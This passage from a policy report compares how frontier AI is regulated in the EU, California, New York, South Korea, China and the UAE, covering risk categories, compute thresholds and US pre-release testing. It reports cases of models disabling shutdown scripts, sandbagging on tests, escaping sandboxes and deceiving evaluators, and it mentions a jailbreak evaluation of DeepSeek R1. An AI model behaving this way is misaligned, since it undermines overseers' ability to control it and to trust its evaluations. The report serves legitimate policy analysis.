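- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

The code covers more cyberattack risks than SB 53 does, because it includes models that make human attackers more effective as well as models that attack on their own. It also treats loss of control as a danger in itself, without requiring that it cause a stated number of casualties.

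Signatories must also look beyond these four risks. The code suggests that they consider, among other things, discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. Because the EU's rules cover fundamental rights, a model that discriminated against millions of people could pose a systemic risk in Europe even if it could not physically injure anyone. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more risks and a wider set of harms than any current American state law. It is less precise than California's law, which lets a developer test a scenario against fixed numbers. A developer in Europe has to judge what "significant" means, and the AI Office may disagree.

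### The risk classes in China's Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from the regulator's data and technology centre. The framework is therefore good evidence of official thinking, though it is not law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version similarly, as a statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

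TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) classifies risks by their origin:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities.
- Application risks arise when people misuse or abuse AI, or when AI agents and robots go wrong while carrying out tasks.
- Secondary risks are the effects of AI on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. This class includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

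Many of the entries concern risks that arise in ordinary use and don't require a frontier model. The first inherent risk on the list is hallucination, in which a model invents facts. Others include biased decisions, badly labelled training data and leaks of personal information. The application risks include robots that injure people because they misread their surroundings, and companion machines that encourage emotional dependence.

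Under supply-chain security, China's framework warns of countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. It does not name the United States, but the description fits American chip controls, so a central instrument of Washington's AI policy is on China's list of AI safety risks. Shared headings therefore do not always indicate agreement.

Besides classifying risks, the framework calls for grading their severity by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it, and then choosing measures to suit the grade. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) lists this grading approach among the main changes from earlier versions. It can cover a far wider range of systems than California's definition, but those three factors do not specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk catastrophic.

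The TC260 series has covered weapons since Version 1.0, which warned in 2024 that AI could help non-experts design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Other Chinese documents have covered fewer dangers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a government white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but not other AI-related weapons risks or cyber misuse. Official attention to biology seems to have increased since then. A September 2026 issue of *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from AI in biology as well as loss of control.

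### What Framework 3.0 says about loss of control

Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework treated loss of control as a future risk. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, according to this version, nobody could rule out an AI that acquired resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

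Version 3.0 keeps the principle but treats part of the danger as current. Under inherent risks, it says that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed note cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, some deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, and some broke out of isolated test environments and entered real systems outside. American and European safety researchers would be familiar with all of these behaviours. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety evaluations less reliable.

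The framework's preface says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, with models learning and optimising autonomously and improving themselves recursively, so that each improvement helps produce the next. TC260 says that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control needs "attention and vigilance". The framework goes further than SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers evasion of control but does not mention self-improvement. It is close to the EU code, which names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible sources of lost control.

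None of this creates a legal duty. The principle on loss of control calls for China to build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response that would keep AI under human control at all times. The preface does not tell developers to measure self-improvement, report it or stop at a given level. Another passage promises active study of consensus guidelines for catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that the committee considers the matter unsettled. The law professor Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may use when they oversee products. In the EU, by contrast, assessing and mitigating systemic risk is a statutory duty.

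China's closest thing to an operational rule on the subject is the guidelines on AI agents that the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued in May 2026. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, call for developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and say that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines carry less legal weight than the 2023 ministerial rules on generative AI, although a Reuters report published by AsiaOne says they "require" the improvements.

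It is harder to judge how high loss of control ranks among Beijing's priorities. President Xi Jinping said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and the framework uses nearly the same phrase. But Concordia AI also reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control of artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low governance priority because it was unlikely in the near term. That ranking came before Framework 3.0, and official concern has probably grown since.

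### South Korea and G42

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the businesses responsible for very large models to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The article that imposes these duties does not specify the risks. It leaves the details of compliance to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which could add a list of dangers without an amendment to the act.

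South Korea's act is more specific about uses. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems in listed fields that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Like the EU, South Korea is concerned about rights, but it ties that concern mainly to what people use AI for. Developers could comply by assessing the same four dangers as the EU code, and many probably will, since the same companies sell in both markets. Even if they do, the act itself is not evidence that South Korea has adopted the EU's list.

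G42's framework, which stands in for the UAE in the convergence argument, has the shortest list. It sets capability thresholds for two of the four dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model that reaches a threshold could facilitate such threats and would need stricter safeguards. The framework has no separate thresholds for manipulation or loss of control.

### Cyberattack as common ground

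The June 2026 US order is narrower still, because its voluntary framework selects models for their cyber capability. A model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of pathogens would not qualify on that ground. Taken alone, the order is evidence that the White House takes only one of the four dangers seriously. CAISI's testing agreements with five developers are broader, since CSIS describes them as covering national security implications in general.

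Framework 3.0 gives cyber risk its own heading. It describes how attackers with little skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and how defences based on fixed rules fall behind. It also describes agents that form an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework therefore covers both human attackers, whom SB 53 probably leaves out, and autonomous ones, which SB 53 includes.

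Washington and Beijing both fear cyberattacks that use AI, but they worry about different attackers. The day before TC260 released the framework, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems China most depends on, according to AsiaOne. The US government also regards these companies' models as tools for defending its own networks. The shared fear may help the two governments agree to keep such models away from criminals, but it gives neither a reason to limit its own capabilities.

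### Which texts cover manipulation

Among the main frontier texts, only the EU code makes large-scale manipulation a risk that developers must assess under a binding law, although the code is just one, voluntary way to comply with that law. The AI Act separately bans AI practices that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and this ban covers AI systems of any size.

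China addresses large-scale persuasion mostly by controlling content, through the security assessments and labels that its binding rules require. Version 1.0 of the TC260 framework warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare", including false news and interference in other countries' affairs. The research framework by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI does treat large-scale persuasion as a frontier danger, in terms much closer to the EU's. South Korea's act also requires labelling. Labels help people recognise machine-made content, but they do not measure how well a model can persuade.

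SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act omit manipulation. SB 53's list of crimes includes theft by false pretences, so the law could cover a very large autonomous fraud, but it could not cover an influence campaign that changed an election without injuring anyone or damaging property. Free-speech law is probably part of the reason for the omission. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California statute against deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment, and requiring developers to suppress a model's ability to persuade would invite a similar challenge.

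The word also covers different concerns. The EU code refers to democratic processes and fundamental rights, while the Chinese texts stress sovereignty and social order. Beijing might treat a campaign as a danger even if Brussels regarded it as legitimate criticism of a government. Of the four items on the Strategic Foresight Group's list, this one looks least likely to get a common definition.

### What a count of laws can show

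When a comparison covers only a few prominent texts, an author can pick the document from each country that suits the argument. A larger sample reduces that problem. In November 2026, Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, published a comparison of 84 AI laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions, an average of more than four each.

Counts from a sample like this can show how common a type of provision is, such as a duty to assess risks, but they are less useful for comparing which frontier dangers the rules cover. California's SB 53 and South Korea's act would both count as requiring risk assessment, although only SB 53 names the dangers to be assessed. New York's amended act copies California's definition, so counting both would count the same idea twice. A sample restricted to laws and regulations would also omit Framework 3.0 and G42's policy, which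 provide most of the evidence for China and the UAE.

Convergence is also a change over time, so a single count can't show it. If 60 of 84 laws required risk assessments, to take an invented figure, governments might be moving closer together or might always have agreed on that point. Finding out would require counting the laws at two dates, using the same categories, and counting those that apply to frontier models separately.

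## Thresholds that decide which models are covered

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute to help decide which models they cover, and the main bill in the US Congress would do the same. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The June 2026 US order, China's Framework 3.0 and G42's policy select systems by what they can do or how people use them. Even the laws that share a threshold attach different conditions to it and count compute differently.

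| Measure | Main test | Further conditions | Who can change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate smaller models | Commission, by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million triggers extra duties | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California | As in California | Legislature |
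| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects | Government, by decree |
| United States, June 2026 order | Classified tests of cyber ability | None | NSA director, after consultation |
| United States, FRONTIER Act (bill, July text) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending set two higher tiers | A Commerce under secretary, upwards only |
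| China, Framework 3.0 | Setting, level of intelligence and scale of use | None | TC260 |
| United Arab Emirates, G42 framework | Biological and cyber abilities | None | G42 |

### The EU's presumption

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends.

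A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must present evidence that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification. A model that used a lot of training compute but produced disappointing results is the obvious candidate for a successful rebuttal.

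The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The Commission can therefore cover a dangerous model trained with less compute without new legislation.

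The result also depends on what counts as training. One of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts and officials interpret it, counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining (the first and usually the largest stage), fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data. CSIS also lists a lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP for the basic duties on documentation and copyright. That figure comes from Commission guidelines and is only indicative.

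### California and New York

Under SB 53, training compute determines which developers are covered, and revenue determines how much they must do. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

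A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The law therefore appears not to cover a small firm that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has basic disclosure and reporting duties even if it doesn't pass the revenue test. CSIS incorrectly describes the statute as covering only models whose developers pass that test.

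The legislature narrowed the test before passing the bill. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), the sponsors responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. The Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

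The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* currently defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer in substance as California does, including how it treats later training. From 2028, the office that administers the act must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends.

New York originally used a different test, which covered two kinds of model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The first kind had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was distilled from a model of the first kind, meaning that developers trained a smaller model on the larger one's outputs, at a cost above $5 million. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments replaced spending with revenue as the test of a large developer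 and dropped the separate rule for distilled models.

### South Korea

South Korea's compute figure is one of three conditions, and a system must meet all of them before the safety duties apply. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) locates the rules in Article 32 of the act and Article 24 of the decree. The Business Software Alliance's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), an industry filing from August, gives the conditions:

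- cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the use of the most advanced AI technology in building and operating the system;
- a risk of broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Under South Korea's test, a developer above 10^26 FLOP could therefore argue that its model no longer uses the most advanced technology, or that its likely effects are limited. California's law allows neither argument, so South Korea's test is narrower in this respect, even though both use the same compute figure.

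The ministry's draft notice on carrying out the safety duties counts all training-related computation, such as data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets a developer exclude computation that did not materially contribute to better performance. The Business Software Alliance objects that the draft does not define a material contribution. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, so it has an interest in narrow coverage, but the objection seems fair. A failed experiment may teach engineers a great deal without adding anything to the final model, and it is unclear from the draft whether that compute counts.

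The alliance's other complaint concerns companies that modify a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8×10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 3×10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, bringing the total to 1.01×10^26. If the model meets the other two conditions and the change is "substantial", another undefined term, the customer takes on all the safety duties, including assessing risks from training it never saw, and the original developer has none. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this problem. As a rule of thumb, they treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute.

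South Korea may change or drop its compute test. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group to review the act. The alliance, which takes part in the review, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

### The federal order and the bills in Congress

Trump's June 2026 order, which contains no compute figure, tells agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.

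This approach can cover a small model with unusual hacking skill and leave out a huge one without it, which no compute threshold can do. Its main drawback is unpredictability, because a company planning a training run can estimate its FLOP in advance but cannot know how the finished model will score on secret tests. Outsiders also have no way to check whether officials have applied the threshold consistently. Since participation is voluntary, these defects matter less than they would in a binding law.

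The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July text, uses California's compute line and also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill differs in how it classifies companies, combining revenue with spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

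A laboratory could train a model above the compute threshold, spend $2 billion of investors' money and earn $100 million in three years. SB 53 would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer because its revenue is too low, while the FRONTIER Act would treat it as a large one. The federal test is probably better suited to this industry, because companies can spend heavily on models long before they have many customers.

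A new under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill directs the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances generally let developers get the same abilities from less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, but only Congress could do that.

Other federal proposals have used similar figures. The Forbes article reposted by the GCSP reports that the draft Great American AI Act aimed to set a compute threshold comparable to South Korea's. An earlier bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have let the energy secretary propose a new definition, subject to Congress's approval.

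### China's grading principles and G42's thresholds

The Forbes article claims that the TC260 framework "carves out a dedicated tier" for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. It cites no passage, and because it was published in July 2026, it must be referring to a version before 3.0. Version 1.0, from 2024, proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", but gave no figure.

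The grading principle in Framework 3.0 contains no compute figure either. It lists setting, level of intelligence and scale of use as the dimensions for grading, so a small model that helps run a hospital could rank above a much larger one that writes advertisements. Level of intelligence is the closest of these to a frontier test, but it concerns what a system can do rather than how much compute was used to train it.

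Because TC260 leaves its list of dimensions open, assessors could still use compute as one indicator among several. That would be some way from a dedicated tier at 10^26 FLOP. Until someone identifies the passage behind the Forbes claim, China should not count among the jurisdictions that use this line. (China's draft export rules set thresholds of their own, for a different purpose.)

G42 uses two capability thresholds, for biological and cyber threats, regardless of a model's size. This resembles the US order's approach more than South Korea's, although G42 is a company applying the thresholds to its own models.

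### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can add up the compute from their own records of chips and running time. Outsiders usually rely on an approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token. D is the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training requires for each active weight and each token. The model multiplies its input by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as the extra work of handling very long texts, and it does not fully describe reinforcement learning, in which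 the model also has to generate many attempted answers.

A model with 400 billion active parameters (N = 4×10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (D = 4×10^13) has a training compute of C = 9.6×10^25 FLOP. This is almost ten times the EU threshold but 4% short of 10^26. A modest amount of later reinforcement learning would take the model over California's 10^26 threshold, because California counts that compute.

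If the developer raises N to 10^12 and keeps the same data, C becomes 2.4×10^26, which is above both lines.

The third case is a sparse model, which contains many groups of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose it has 2.5 trillion parameters, of which only 100 billion are active for each token. With the same 40 trillion tokens, C = 6 × 10^11 × 4×10^13 = 2.4×10^25. This is over the EU line but less than a quarter of 10^26.

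| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Above 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smaller | 400 billion | 400 billion | 9.6×10^25 | Yes | No | No |
| Dense, larger | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2.4×10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sparse | 100 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.4×10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |

A threshold of two trillion total parameters would cover only the sparse model, which used the least compute of the three, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the larger dense model. Two regulators who both intend to cover the largest models can therefore cover entirely different ones if they measure size differently.

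### How many models each line covers

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute of notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On these estimates, the EU's presumption covers around eighteen models and the American state threshold covers three.

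The true figures are probably higher. The list of three includes no models from Anthropic or Google, which make some of the strongest. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so a model can be missing because nobody outside the company can estimate its compute with confidence. The count also predates the releases of the second half of 2026.

South Korea's government arrived at a different count using much the same threshold. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that no domestic or foreign model yet met the 10^26 standard, though the government expected some to do so. All three models on Epoch's list were already public by then. The ministry may have distrusted outside estimates, or it may have been applying the decree's other conditions. In either case, the disagreement shows how much a compute rule depends on developers' own figures.

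There is no equivalent count of models for the US order because the benchmarks are classified. A count would not mean much for Framework 3.0, which grades uses as well as systems.

### The case against compute

Governor Newsom stated the basic objection to these thresholds in his 2024 veto of SB 1047, which CSIS quotes: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This could now happen in several ways.

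Algorithmic progress is the most general reason that a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more models with abilities that once counted as frontier. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, abilities that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2025 would take about 1.1×10^25 at the start of 2027, and the compute needed would fall below the EU's 10^25 line about five weeks later. This is a rough extrapolation, and progress on dangerous skills may be faster or slower than the average.

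Leading developers keep using more compute, so more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year. The threshold has to rise over time if a law is meant to cover only the few leading companies, but fall if it is meant to cover every model above a given level of danger. SB 53's annual review is supposed to keep the law's definition at the frontier, although the legislature concedes in its findings that models behind the frontier may also become dangerous.

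DeepSeek's models provide the clearest evidence from 2025. The Chinese company trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to produce the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. OpenAI reported 36.7% for GPT-4.5, one of the three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

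The American and Korean rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this does not always bring a more capable model under the rules. The score of R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same exam during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3 itself. Adding a few per cent to the compute total would not have pushed the model over any threshold. Counting reinforcement learning matters more when developers use it on a very large scale, as xAI said it had done for Grok 4.

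Distillation can transfer some of these gains to much smaller models. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, and it scored 55.5% on the exam, also above GPT-4.5. New York's original law would have missed this model because it covered a distilled model only if the model it learned from was above the threshold. CSIS doubts that mentioning distillation in a law solves the problem, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful. The EU partly addresses this by including synthetic data, which can add the compute a developer spends generating training examples to the model's total.

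Finally, none of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses at run time, when it works on a user's problem. R1-Zero's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when it answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, with no further training. Adding run-time compute to the total would not fix this, because the amounts are too small. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses roughly 2×10^17 FLOP to write a million tokens. Even 64 attempts of that length would use less than a millionth of the training compute in the sparse example above.

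### Replies in defence of compute

These results come from a mathematics exam, which is a poor guide to overall danger. The 7-billion-parameter model started from one that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so it had not necessarily caught up with GPT-4.5 in other fields. GPT-4.5 had much broader factual knowledge, which may matter more than contest mathematics when someone wants help with a pathogen.

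Defenders can also point out that crossing the threshold requires a developer to look for dangers, or at least disclose more about the model, and doesn't mean the model is dangerous. Such a filter can tolerate some errors, especially if it is easy to apply. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria. It is harder for outsiders to verify, as the conflicting counts suggest, but chips and electricity are still easier to check than a company's description of what its model can do.

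Developers can run capability tests only once they have something to test, which may be too late if the danger arises during training or internal use. The results also depend on the testers' skill, and a model may deliberately underperform. Spending and revenue are easier to audit, but they describe the company, not the model. Michigan's bill, for example, applies to developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million in total in the previous year. CSIS thinks these thresholds were aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, but they would also cover harmless models from any developer with a large enough budget.

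The objections are strongest against a compute threshold used alone. The EU presumes that models above a low threshold are covered, lets developers rebut that presumption, and can designate other models. In principle, this answers most of the objections, provided that the Commission notices a dangerous small model in time. California has no comparable way to cover smaller developers. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial risk, but the legislature would still have had to pass a new law to cover them.

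### The proposed international band

The Forbes article's reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP would leave open which models are covered. The larger dense model in the worked cases, at 2.4×10^26 FLOP, would be covered if a regime set its threshold at the bottom of the band but not if it set it at the top. The EU's threshold is below the band, so the EU would have to either keep its wider coverage alongside the international standard or give some of it up.

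The article's second test, which requires abilities "well beyond the prior state of the art", would make the combined standard much narrower than the EU's, under which matching the most advanced models is enough. It would also favour laboratories that follow others. If one laboratory releases a model with a dangerous new ability and a rival reproduces that ability six months later, the rival's model is just as dangerous but fails the test because it is no longer beyond the state of the art.

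## Government testing before release in the United States

The US government tests some frontier models before release, partly under agreements with developers and partly under the voluntary scheme that President Trump's June 2026 order set up. No federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing. But in June the government forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6, which came out 13 days late. Critics say this amounts to licensing, which the White House denies.

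### The steps in the June order

The White House order describes the following steps, all of them optional for developers:

1. A developer asks whether its model reaches the NSA's classified cyber threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
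3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be earlier than the public release date that news reports often use. A developer that planned to supply partners on 1 March and the public on 1 April could give officials access from 30 January, about two months before the general launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, and nothing in the order stops a developer from offering only two.

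The order doesn't specify a response to worrying results. It sets no pass mark for release and gives officials no power to require repairs or stop a launch. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A high score mainly leads to an invitation to release the model in stages, so that network defenders can use it before attackers do.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The June order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But CAISI, part of NIST, was already testing frontier models and later tested GPT-5.6.

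CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and they did not cover the other frontier developers.

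Three of those developers joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluations and other research. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

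Under the new agreements, developers may supply versions of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing the public version shows how often the model refuses harmful requests, but it may still be able to carry out the requests it refuses. Removing the safeguards lets testers see what a thief, or a user who had found a way around the refusals, could get from the model.

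CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons, which the June order's cyber benchmark leaves out.

### What a published evaluation looks like

The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its launch in December 2024. This was one of the few pre-release tests with published results. The institutes compared o1 with earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development.

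In the American cyber test, o1 attempted 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model solved 35%. It also solved three cryptography problems in the set that none of the others had solved. The American tests in the other two fields found smaller differences.

The two institutes published their findings about two weeks after o1's launch and called them preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. A comparison of this kind can show that a new model is better at hacking than its predecessors, but not how good a model must be before release becomes unsafe. The institutes did not say whether OpenAI should release o1.

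CAISI has also evaluated models that were already public. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Using a common technique for getting around refusals, testers got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result could warn potential users, but it came too late to affect the release because DeepSeek had already published the weights.

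### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later but did not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

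On 4 August, officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) named the attendees in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* but was unsure whether the text they saw was final. Attending did not commit a company to taking part, and the administration did not publish a list of participants.

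The framework will exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption has an effect only if some of these models reach the NSA's cyber threshold. Those are the models for which testing before release matters most, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are public. A model's price is a poor guide to how well it can hack, though the administration may have wanted to spare small developers a review they could not afford.

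Smaller and open-source developers were also mostly missing from the August previews, which is a problem if the exemption does not cover all of them. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) names Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology as the group's leaders. Their argument is strong because a large laboratory that knows the procedure can plan a launch around it, while a start-up with an unusually capable model may not learn about the procedure until an official contacts it.

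The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unknowns that included which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord, separate from the framework, on internal controls, external auditors and oversight by company boards, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In December the six companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments with deadlines gives the government access to a model before release, so the six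 signatories should not be counted as participants in the testing scheme.

### The models the government held back

The best-documented government interventions took place in June and July 2026, before the framework was ready. They show how officials acted without it, but are weaker evidence of how the finished framework works.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were already available. The company withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic disputed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Officials then worked with the company on stronger security and eased the restrictions around the start of July. This compulsory, post-release measure was based on export law rather than the voluntary scheme.

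The GPT-5.6 case is closer to pre-release review. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

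OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but instead began a limited preview that day. Access started with 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. After more meetings with officials, OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. It is unclear how much the test results and the meetings each contributed to that outcome.

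Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model it announced on 21 July. Forlini mentions no delay in that case. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of another new model over safety concerns, but Rugaber and colleagues attribute that decision to the company and describe no government role.

### The dispute over de facto licensing

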